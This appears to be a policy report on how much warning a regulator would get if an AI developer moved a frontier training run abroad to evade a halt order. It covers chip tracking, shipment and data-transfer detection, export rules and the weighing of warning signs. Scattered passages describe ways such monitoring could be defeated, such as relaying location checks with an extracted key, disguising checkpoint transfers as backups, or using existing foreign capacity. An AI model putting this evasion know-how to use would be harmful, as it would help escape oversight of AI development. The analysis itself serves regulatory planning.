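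Commercial data companies also offer some countries' shipment records, which can name the sender and the product. In October 2024, Bloomberg used such records to report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers designed for AI chips between April and August. The public learned of the shipments two to seven months after they happened. Many countries don't release records this detailed, and a buyer that used an unfamiliar subsidiary might still go unnoticed.

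### Chip location checks

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometers between the two:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

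Suppose a developer has registered a chip in Dalton, Georgia, and the server is in Atlanta. A reply within three milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A reply from Narvik, about 7,000 kilometers away, would take at least 70 milliseconds. Network congestion can also delay replies, so a single slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, but consistently slow replies would justify an inspection.

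The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and leaves a device in Georgia to reply in the chip's place. The developer can also unplug the chip. The server then gets no reply, which could mean either that the chip was removed or that the power was cut.

In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, but it made installation optional for customers. Earlier that year, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which as introduced would require location checks on exported advanced chips within 180 days of enactment. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location. BIS's summary of the Remote access rule does not list location checks among the rule's changes.

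These location checks would be most useful for detecting used chips moved out of a data center in the developer's home country. If a developer openly installs new chips in Norway, the checks will only confirm that the chips are there. If it rents an existing cluster there, the chips won't have moved, and the checks don't show who is using them.

### Chain of custody

Researchers have proposed a register that would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onward. Owners would have to report every sale or move, and inspectors would check a random sample. No such general register covers American developers' chips.

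A small sample can expose a large removal. Suppose the register lists 100,000 chips at a home site and the developer has secretly sent 11,900 of them abroad. An inspector picks 25 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips:

chance that all 25 are still there = 0.881^25 ≈ 4%

The inspector would therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one chip missing. This assumes that the developer can't put false serial numbers on other chips, and that the inspection happens while the chips are still on their way. An annual inspection might happen long after training had finished.

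BIS introduced a similar program in 2024 for foreign data centers that want advance approval to receive American chips. To join, an operator must pass a review by several agencies and may have to commit to security measures, regular reports and on-site inspections, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. BIS then lists the approved site by name and location. But the program is an alternative to individual licenses, so it has little appeal for a developer sending chips to a country where the export doesn't need a license.

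### From shipment to training

Once chips leave the factory, transport and bring-up are all that remains if the hall is ready. Transport might take one to three weeks, including customs, and bring-up takes between 19 days and about three months. The lead time from departure is therefore about 26 to 111 days. The other estimates also assume a hall with power and suitable cooling:

| Warning sign | Lead time | Basis |
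|---|---|---|
| Order for new chips | About 4 to 12 months | Calculated, with an assumed delivery time |
| License application | About 2 to 6.5 months | Calculated; assumes 1 to 3 months for the decision |
| Removal of chips from a home data center | About 1 to 4.5 months | Calculated; assumes 1 to 3 weeks to dismantle and pack them |
| New chips leave the factory | 26 to 111 days | Calculated, with an assumed transport time |
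| Chips arrive at the site | 19 days to 3 months | Fast figure observed once, slow figure assumed |

If construction or the power supply is delayed, the chips may sit in storage, which would lengthen the lead time. The lead time could be shorter than the table suggests if the developer starts training on the first part of a delivery.

The usable lead time depends heavily on how the regulator finds out. These figures are measured from when new chips leave the factory and allow 30 days for a response, as in the earlier examples.

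| How the regulator learns of the shipment | Reporting delay | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the seller on the day of departure | None | −4 to 81 days |
| Taiwan's monthly trade figures | About 14 to 44 days | −48 to 67 days |
| US monthly trade figures, if the chips leave from the United States | About 35 to 65 days | −69 to 46 days |
| Half-yearly reports, if BIS used its older timetable | 32 to 215 days | −219 to 49 days |

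Requiring notice to BIS 25 days before departure would raise the range to 21–106 days. This is the only arrangement considered here that leaves time to act even when transport and bring-up go as fast as possible.

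## What do transfers of data and model weights reveal?

A developer that rents a cluster abroad doesn't need to ship chips, but it still has to transfer its files there. A new run requires the training data and code. Continuing a run that began at home also requires the latest checkpoint. According to 虎嗅, that file includes the weights, the optimizer state and random seeds (the starting values for the software's random choices).

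### Sixty hard drives

In the best-documented transfer of this kind, four engineers flew a Chinese AI developer's data to Malaysia in March 2025. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, doesn't name the developer but says that each engineer had a suitcase with 15 hard drives. Together the 60 drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for a data center where the developer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips.

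The developer had used the same data center in July 2024, through a Singapore subsidiary. Later that year Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. If it registered the company after that request, it did so at most about five months before the flight. An official who found the registration would not have known which developer was behind it.

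The engineers prepared at home for more than eight weeks, then split the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a trip in 2024, they had packed their drives in one piece of luggage. By June they were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The run was small by frontier standards. If each server held eight H100s, the cluster had 2,400 chips, which would need about 120 days to perform 10^25 operations and more than three years for 10^26.

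There is no sign that any government noticed the trip at the time. The Journal published its story on 12 June, about three months after the flight, and a week later Malaysia was still checking the press reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

### How long does a transfer take?

The length of a transfer depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. A byte has eight bits, and network speeds are in bits per second:

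time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

At 100 megabits per second: 80×10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^8 = 6.4 million seconds ≈ 74 days

At 10 gigabits per second: 80×10^12 × 8 ÷ 10^10 = 64,000 seconds ≈ 18 hours

The engineers expected an internet transfer to take months. If "months" means at least two, their connection ran at about 120 megabits per second or less. That is slow for a company training AI models, although traffic between China and the rest of the world is often slow. Cloud companies sell dedicated connections of 10 and 100 gigabits per second, and an American frontier developer would probably use one.

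Errors about the size of a dataset can greatly change the estimated transfer time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reported 80 terabytes on each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, which is 60 times the Journal's figure. Hard drives with a capacity of 80 terabytes were not on sale. A transfer of 4.8 petabytes would take 44 days at 10 gigabits per second.

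Weights are much smaller than most training datasets. Moonshot's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 75 minutes.

A full checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. A common training method stores a two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte copy of it, and two four-byte running averages. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or about 39 terabytes for a model the size of K3. Some newer methods keep only one running average, which would reduce the total to 28 terabytes.

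Text for a new training run falls in the same size range. Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At an assumed four bytes per token, that is 62 terabytes.

| Files | Size | 100 megabits per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5.6 TB | 5 days | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |
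| Full checkpoint of the same model | 39 TB | 36 days | 9 hours | 52 minutes |
| Text, 15.5 trillion tokens | 62 TB | 57 days | 14 hours | 83 minutes |
| The Malaysian dataset | 80 TB | 74 days | 18 hours | 107 minutes |

These times are calculated for a connection running at full speed. Real transfers are slower, but at a quarter of the rated speed, the 80 terabytes would still take only three days on a 10-gigabit connection. Large video collections could take weeks.

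A developer can also start training once the first part of the dataset arrives, and send the rest as the run needs it. Sending 62 terabytes over a 96-day run requires only about 60 megabits per second, which many home broadband connections can provide. The developer would have to shuffle the data beforehand so that the first part was a fair sample of the rest.

A developer could also send checkpoints abroad long before it needed to move. Companies keep copies of important files in distant places in case of a fire or technical failure. If a developer routinely stored its checkpoints at a foreign site, the newest one might already be there when a halt order arrived, and its transfer would have looked like any other backup.

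### Who can see the files leave?

The developer's own security team is best placed to detect a transfer, because it can see which files are leaving, who approved the transfer and where they are going. Some developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold their weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them. Somebody would have to raise that limit to send a full checkpoint quickly, and doing so would create an internal record and make more employees aware of the plan. But a regulator won't learn any of this unless an employee reports it or an investigator asks for the logs.

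The cloud company that stores the files can see how much data the customer moves and between which regions. It usually charges for these transfers, but the charge would be easy to miss. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte, copying a 39-terabyte checkpoint to another region would cost about $800, compared with $139 million in rent for the cluster. If the developer encrypts the files with its own keys, the cloud company can't read them in storage and has to guess what they are from their size.

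A network carrier sees less, because it can measure the traffic between two addresses but encryption hides the contents. The transfer would also be a tiny share of the traffic on the line. A modern undersea cable can carry more than 200 terabits per second, so a transfer at 10 gigabits per second would use at most one part in 20,000 of its capacity. Large cloud companies also own cables and private networks, so an independent carrier might never handle a transfer between two of the same company's data centers.

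Carriers and cloud companies don't normally report their customers' transfers to a regulator. Investigators can demand records, and an intelligence agency may be able to monitor some traffic, but they would need a reason to single out one transfer among many similar ones. Developers copy finished models to data centers around the world so that users get faster answers. A model the size of K3 might therefore cross a border several times in the week of its release without anyone planning to train abroad.

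The size of a transfer can help to show whether a data center will train a model or only run it for customers. Running a model requires the weights but not the optimizer state, so sending 5.6 terabytes to a site that only serves customers would not be odd, but sending 39 would be. Training data would be even harder to explain there. The cloud company is the outsider most likely to notice, since it knows what the customer normally keeps at each location. But a developer could split the files into smaller transfers or describe them as backups.

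Even this clue may be missing if the developer wants to train an existing model further. The developer can start from the finished weights with a new optimizer state, and those weights may already be at the foreign site for ordinary commercial reasons.

### The control on model weights

For about 22 months, US export rules included a control on sending the most advanced closed model weights abroad, but officials never enforced it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created it in January 2025 under the classification number ECCN 4E091. (An ECCN is the code that tells exporters which restrictions apply to an item.)

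The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending them to any other country required a license. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the control excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one. It also applied to some weights produced abroad. For example, the weights of a model trained in Norway on Nvidia chips could need an American license before they went to a third country.

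Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. The Remote access rule removed the text on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions that BIS deleted.

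Enforcement might not have made much difference to a developer moving a run abroad. A developer starting a run from scratch in another country has to send only data and code, not weights. A checkpoint from a partly finished run might also have been exempt. For example, a checkpoint sent abroad 60% of the way through a run of 10^26 operations would have taken only 6×10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold. But a run of 1.5×10^27 operations, the guess for Anthropic's postponed model, would have passed the threshold after about 7% of the work.

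The rule also had an exception for 17 destinations besides the United States, including Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom. A developer could send weights without a license to an eligible recipient that gave written assurances and stored the weights in a sufficiently secure facility. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, from the law firm Wiley, the exception for weights depended on where the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. An American developer sending weights to its own subsidiary might therefore have qualified. Hogan Lovells mentions a duty to send the assurances to BIS only for very large chip orders, so BIS might not have known about the transfer.

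Guidance in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated it as a red flag if a cloud company helped certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model above the threshold. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This red flag did not apply to American developers.

### Would any other rule make a transfer reportable?

BIS has long treated sending source code or other software out of the country as an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But most exports of commercial software to a country like Norway need no license, and the exporter generally doesn't have to report them.

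BIS can require a single company to get export licenses by sending it a letter, as it did with Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter required a license for any export of the Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). While it was in force, Anthropic would presumably have needed a license to send the models' weights to a foreign cluster. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the letter had not required a review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reports. The government withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

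BIS could send a similar letter to a developer it suspects of planning to move a training run offshore, but the letter's legal basis would be open to challenge. One of the two powers that BIS cited concerns the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS would find it hard to argue that this risk applies to a developer's own cluster in Norway. The other power allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which seems a better fit. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued over the June letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. BIS would also need to know about the plan before it could write to the developer.

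Some transfers may fall under rules written for other purposes. Privacy law may restrict a dataset that contains personal information, and drives carried in a suitcase may need a customs declaration. An official reading either filing would see personal records or used electronics and have no particular reason to suspect a training run. California and New York require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents, but a developer copying its own files to its own servers would probably not count as one.

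### From transfer to training

The lead times below assume that the foreign cluster is ready and that the developer sends its files last:

| Warning sign | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Order for a new high-speed line to the site | 1 to 3 months | Assumed installation time |
| 80 TB sent at 100 megabits per second | About 74 days | Calculated; training waits for the whole dataset |
| Hard drives sent by air | 2 days to 1 week | Assumed time for travel, customs and copying |
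| 80 TB sent at 10 gigabits per second | About 18 hours | Calculated |
| Full checkpoint sent at 10 gigabits per second | About 9 hours | Calculated, with an assumed training method |
| Data sent during the run | Less than an hour | Assumed |

A developer would give more warning if it sent its files as soon as it got access to the cluster and then spent weeks testing the machines. But it could test the machines with made-up data and send the real files after the tests.

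If the cloud company reported the transfer as it began and the regulator needed 30 days to act, the regulator's order would come about 44 days before the transfer finished on the slow connection, but 29 days after training had started on the 10-gigabit connection. A reporting duty would therefore have to apply before the transfer to stop a developer with a fast connection. A 60-day notice period would give the regulator time to act with about 30 days to spare, if the developer obeyed it.

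## How can preparation to leave be told from ordinary foreign expansion?

A developer preparing to move a training run abroad might open a foreign office, hire engineers there, rent chips and copy files across a border. A developer with a growing foreign business does the same things. The value of a sign therefore depends on *base rates*, meaning how common leaving and ordinary expansion each are before that sign is considered. Nobody can measure how often developers leave, since there is no known case of an American developer moving a training run to escape a halt order. Ordinary expansion is easier to count, because companies announce much of it.

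### What American developers already have abroad

OpenAI's largest foreign project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster near Abu Dhabi. It is part of a five-gigawatt campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the campus's first two buildings, for 200 megawatts, are complete. The head of G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says the UAE could export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

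Anthropic has the largest site on the list, a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus in Queensland, Australia. It also has offices in London, Dublin and Zurich and had planned others in Paris and Munich, according to Reuters' *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* (2025). In Asia and the Pacific, it had offices in Japan and South Korea and was adding India and Australia, according to Structure Research's *Anthropic opens offices in APAC; India and Australia; compute implications*. The company has an obvious commercial reason to expand abroad, since it found in 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude comes from outside the United States.

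Microsoft has committed A$25 billion to Australia, according to the Australian government's Austrade page *Global AI leaders bet on Australia's success*. Google, Meta and xAI announced the projects in the table in 2025 or earlier, so some plans may have changed.

| Developer | Main foreign sites and commitments | Stated purpose | Offices and laboratories abroad (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate UAE, 1 GW planned; an agreement to take capacity in Sydney | AI services for local customers and export | London, Dublin, Tokyo, Singapore |
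| Anthropic | Queensland, 2.16 GW planned | Running finished models, according to one anonymous source | London, Dublin, Zurich, Tokyo, Seoul |
| Google | Data centers in Europe, Asia and Chile; a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India | Cloud and AI services | London, the headquarters of Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Data centers in dozens of countries; A$25 billion for Australia; capacity at Narvik in Norway | AI and cloud capacity, cybersecurity, digital skills | Research laboratories in Britain, India and China |
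| Meta | Data centers in Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Singapore | Running its social networks | AI researchers in Paris and London |
| xAI | 500 MW planned in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company | AI computing and access to xAI's Grok model | Dublin, through its social network X |

All six developers have or plan a foreign data center, so having one doesn't distinguish a developer that is about to leave. Size doesn't help much either, because a large training run can use just a fraction of a foreign site's capacity. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 28 megawatts on recent chips, which is a seventh of the capacity of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi and just over 1% of what Anthropic plans in Queensland.

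The money for one training run would also be hard to notice among Anthropic's other spending. The company plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing power (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Renting a cluster for one run of 10^26 operations, at the $139 million calculated earlier, would cost about one four-thousandth of that. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, more than six times the total at the end of 2025 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Reserving capacity early is normal too. Anthropic secures computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and often commits to a building before it commits to the chips.

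These totals include American sites, and most of the activity is still in the United States. Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy say the country dominates the worldwide construction of AI data centers. A developer that cut its American commitments while adding foreign ones would go against that pattern, so the combination deserves more attention than a foreign project alone.

### How an ordinary project looks from outside

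Anthropic's Queensland project produced many of the signs a regulator would look for, in roughly the order it would expect them.

In March 2026 Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government. By late June it was recruiting for eight computing roles in Australia and Japan, according to The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026). In early July the Australian Financial Review obtained confidential tender documents showing that Anthropic wanted at least 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity in Australia, with one gigawatt in use by the end of 2027, according to *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026).

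News of a lease with Zerra DC, a Singapore-based developer, followed on 16 September. Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* reports that the Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, confirmed that Anthropic was coming. Sean (2026) reports in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* that the project passed a federal check on 25 November and was then waiting for the local council.

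Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development can't have prompted the project, because the tender was already circulating in July. The timing could look suspicious because news of the lease came within days of the essay, when the heads of several laboratories were discussing limits.

Companies also have good commercial reasons to build in Australia. In *Anthropic 斥资150亿美元赴澳"圈地" 1.4GW 算力*, 赵 points to power shortages and local opposition in the United States. Shortly before the tender became public, the data center company QTS had abandoned a huge project in Virginia after residents protested and sued. Nothing in the public record connects the Queensland site to avoiding a halt order.

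A regulator that only counted signs would have given this project a high score for its foreign hiring, confidential tender, foreign landlord, very large lease and talks with the host government.

### Why a common sign says little

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer is leaving after a sign appears. It combines the probability beforehand, called the *prior*, with the share of leavers and the share of other developers that show the sign:

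probability of leaving = (prior × share of leavers) ÷ (prior × share of leavers + (1 − prior) × share of others)

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1% of developers are preparing to leave. A new foreign lease appears at 90% of leavers and 60% of the others:

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5%

The lease hardly changes the estimate, even though nearly every leaver has one. Now take a rarer sign, such as shipping working chips out of a home data center, that appears at 30% of leavers and 1% of others:

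(0.01 × 0.3) ÷ (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 23%

The rare sign misses most leavers but is far more informative when it does appear. Counting cases makes the reason clearer. Out of 10,000 imaginary developers, 100 are leavers and 9,900 are not:

| Sign | Leavers showing it | Others showing it | Probability of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foreign lease | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% |
| Chips shipped from home | 30 | 99 | 23% |
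| Both, if independent | 27 | about 59 | 31% |

The strength of each sign depends on the ratio between the two shares, which is 1.5 for the lease (90 ÷ 60) and 30 for the chips (30 ÷ 1). All six developers listed above have or plan a foreign data center, so for them that sign has a ratio of about 1 and barely changes the estimate.

Even at 23%, about three in four alarms would be false. If the rare sign doesn't appear, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.7%, so its absence is weak evidence that the developer isn't preparing to leave.

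The result also depends heavily on the prior probability that a developer is preparing to leave, which nobody knows. If the prior were 0.1%, the shipment of chips would raise the probability to about 3%. If the prior were 20%, perhaps because the developer had just received a halt order and publicly rejected it, the same shipment would raise the probability to 88%. A regulator should therefore take the same sign more seriously after an order than before one.

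There are reasons to think that a given foreign expansion is fairly unlikely to be preparation to leave. Scher observes that companies and individuals typically obey legal prohibitions, partly because they fear getting caught. He informally estimates that criminalizing frontier AI research would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative. It concerns an international ban rather than an order against one company, and it measures total effort rather than the share of companies that would defy the law.

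Watching many signs at once also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a regulator tracks 30 rare signs at six developers, none of which is leaving, and each sign has an independent 1% chance of appearing at each developer in a year. The chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.99^180, or about 84%.

### Signs that come together

The 31% in the table depends on the lease and the shipment being independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely among leavers, or separately among other developers. This is rarely true, because a developer that ships chips abroad needs somewhere to put them and will nearly always have a foreign site as well. If every developer that ships chips also has a foreign lease, the lease adds no evidence beyond the shipment, and the probability stays at 23%.

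In ordinary expansion, one decision can produce several signs. The decision to build in Queensland led to the hiring, the tender, the lease and the government approvals. If a regulator treated those as four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would multiply the odds by about five (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), when the evidence might justify multiplying them by only 1.5.

News coverage can also make one piece of evidence look like several. *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* (Kanchwala) relays a Reuters report on the lease, as other outlets did, and even ten such articles count as only one source. Crisafulli's confirmation was separate evidence.

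*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking compliance through six largely independent methods, including features built into chips, devices that monitor the network, and whistleblower programs. If one method fails, another might still detect the violation. But independent sources can't rule out an innocent explanation that fits all the evidence. If a whistleblower and a bank record both confirm a foreign lease, the regulator can be more certain that the lease exists but still not know why the developer signed it.

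Dependence between signs can also make a combination stronger evidence than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest. An expanding company often signs a foreign lease and sometimes cancels a domestic one, but it has little reason to do both in the same month for clusters of the same size. A regulator would need to judge such combinations as a whole.

### What makes a sign strong?

Nuclear inspectors have long had the same difficulty, because much of the equipment for a weapons program also has civilian uses. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drew up a *physical model* that describes the known routes to weapons-usable material and lists indicators for each step. An indicator is strong if the nuclear activity almost always accompanies it, weak if it has many other causes, and medium if it falls in between.

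Overrating an indicator can mislead analysts. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium centrifuges, but investigators later concluded that the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets.

Signs that a training run will be relocated can be graded the same way. A sign is strong if it is expensive, is hard to reverse and has no other good business reason. The last condition matters most, because developers that are staying rarely show signs that meet it. Anthropic's Australian campus could cost as much as $15 billion and would be hard to undo, but it is weak evidence because other developers build abroad too. Cost and irreversibility mainly help rule out bluffs and contingency plans, since a company is unlikely to spend heavily on a move it doesn't expect to make.

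These grades are judgments, because there are no known cases to test them on:

| Warning sign | Likely ordinary explanation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| New office or subsidiary | Foreign customers | Weak |
| Executives' travel | Sales and meetings with ministers | Weak |
| Large data center or cluster lease abroad | Shortage of power and sites at home | Weak |
| New chips delivered to a foreign site | The same shortage | Weak |
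| Finished weights copied abroad | Faster answers for local users | Weak |
| Cluster engineers hired where the developer has no known site | A project it hasn't announced | Medium |
| Core intellectual property moved to a foreign subsidiary | Tax | Medium |
| Full checkpoint sent to a site that only serves customers | Backup | Medium |
| Foreign lease starting just before a halt law takes effect | The building happened to be ready | Medium |
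| Home cluster given up at a loss while the developer rents a similar one abroad | A failed project or power supply at home | Strong |
| Recent, working chips shipped from home to a foreign site | Few | Strong |
| Headquarters moved abroad | Few for an American developer | Strong |

Most of the strong signs suggest that a developer is building facilities abroad or leaving the country entirely, so a regulator that waited for a strong sign could miss a training run on rented computing capacity abroad.

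Secrecy is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's tender was confidential, as large tenders often are. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UAE was redesigning its campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Iran had damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March and then named Stargate as a target, which could explain a hidden, dispersed design that would normally be alarming. Reuters, which broke the story, could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centers will attract more attention from adversaries, so more operators may have a good reason to keep their sites secret.

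A refusal to answer questions can be informative. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. This presumption is reasonable only if there is a duty to answer. An American developer that declined to discuss a foreign lease today might just be keeping its landlord's prices confidential.

### Warning intelligence

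Military analysts face a similar problem. They list the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, then watch for them. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, wrote a handbook on strategic warning in the early 1970s, later published as *Anticipating Surprise*. She warned against simply counting the completed steps, because an enemy can take many of them during an exercise or a bluff. She wanted analysts to judge what the whole pattern meant and how far it departed from normal behavior. She also took logistics seriously, because moving fuel, ammunition and medical supplies is expensive and does little for a government that only wants to look threatening.

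Logistics are better evidence that an army is preparing for war than parades are. For a developer relocating a training run, the equivalent of logistics is practical work that ordinary expansion wouldn't require, such as adapting a half-finished run to chips at a foreign site. A press release about a foreign partnership is more like a parade. The comparison is imperfect, because armies rarely prepare for war and do so visibly, while developers prepare training runs all the time.

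Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why even good evidence can fail to produce a warning. American officials had plenty of information before Japan attacked in December 1941, including intercepted diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter separated *signals*, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, the much larger body of evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Many of the signals fitted an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union as well as one on Hawaii, and it was obvious only afterwards that they pointed to Hawaii.

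Manus's Singapore subsidiary looked like ordinary expansion until the company moved its headquarters there. If a developer moved a training run offshore, investigators looking back would probably find a lease, a job advertisement and a data transfer that looked like warning signs. To learn whether those signs were useful, they would also have to count how many developers had shown them and stayed.

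### Are public threats to leave a warning?

Threats to leave are easy to make and withdraw. On 24 May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating". Two days later he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave" Europe. OpenAI later opened several European offices.

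Altman was talking about withdrawing a service from customers, not moving a training run. OpenAI did not depend on Europe for its training. Carrying out a threat to leave the United States would cost far more because it would involve the company's own headquarters, staff and clusters.

OpenAI made a milder version of that argument in August 2024, when it wrote that a California AI safety bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill the next month. California passed a narrower law in 2025, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

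A company lobbying against a law has reason to exaggerate its willingness to leave, and one that plans to defy a halt order has reason to keep quiet. Threats to leave might therefore be at least as common among developers that stay as among those that go, in which case a threat would leave the probability that a developer will go unchanged or lower it slightly. A threat could be more useful as evidence of motive if the company also starts spending money on the move.

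### How warnings get missed

Developers often get their computing power through other companies, so the company that will use a site may not appear in its public record. In August 2026 Anthropic, Macquarie and the Singaporean investment fund GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a business that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic, which is an ordinary way to finance buildings. GIC and funds managed by Macquarie's asset management arm will own the business, which will focus on the United States first (Macquarie, 2026).

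Sometimes the user's name isn't public. In March 2026 Firmus announced a contract for about 18,400 Nvidia GB300 chips in Melbourne without naming the customer, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026). If these chips match the B300s in the earlier calculation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 62 days. In some Chinese developers' leases, the contract has also named someone other than the real user.

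A supplier's nationality can also cause false alarms. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Nscale, a British company, $45 billion over six years for computing power at a campus in West Virginia (Hsiao, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly commits US$45 billion to Nscale for AI computing capacity*). An analyst who saw only the payments might mistake the deal for a move abroad.

Foreign investment is a similarly ambiguous sign. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in late 2026 on energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds were discussing a stake in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Money from a possible host country could help a company move there, but AI companies need so much money that they raise it from many places.

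Sites with more than one possible use are harder to judge. Kanchwala's account of the Queensland campus cites one source who said it was for inference, not training. The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic covers forecasting infrastructure needs for both "frontier AI development and deployment", but it applies to the region rather than to one campus, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. Neither shows how Anthropic would use the site in 2028, since a tenant can switch between inference and training.

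The most serious gap concerns a developer that already has capacity abroad. It wouldn't need a new company, lease, building or shipment of chips, because it completed those steps earlier for ordinary reasons. Google and Microsoft own many of their foreign data centers, so there might be no outside landlord to notice a change. The developer would still have to prepare data and code, transfer files and decide to reassign the chips, but most of the evidence for these steps would be inside the company.

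A regulator watching only for new events would notice little in this case. It would need to know beforehand which foreign clusters each developer could use, how many chips those clusters held and whether their networks were fast enough for training. A site can easily escape suspicion, as the Abu Dhabi campus did because the US government publicly supported it.

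## How much warning would a regulator get in a worked case?

The length of the warning depends mainly on how much infrastructure the developer already has abroad. If it starts from bare land, a regulator could see signs more than a year before training begins. If it already runs a large foreign cluster for its customers, there might be no signs outside its own offices until days before.

### The lead times together

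The table runs roughly from the longest lead time to the shortest. The last column describes the evidence for each lead time. Most of the reporting delays are assumptions, because almost no one is required to report these events to the developer's home government.

| Warning sign | Lead time | Likely reporting delay | Who sees it first | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power or planning application | More than 8 months | 1 to 3 months if the file is public | Grid operator, planners | Weak | Assumed |
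| Land clearing | 8 to 19 months, in some places over 3 years | 2 weeks or more | Satellite analysts | Weak | Observed |
| Financing commitment | 8 to 21 months | None if announced, otherwise months | Cloud company, lenders | Weak | Calculated from planned dates |
| Order for new chips | 4 to 12 months | No duty to report | Chip supplier | Weak | Calculated |
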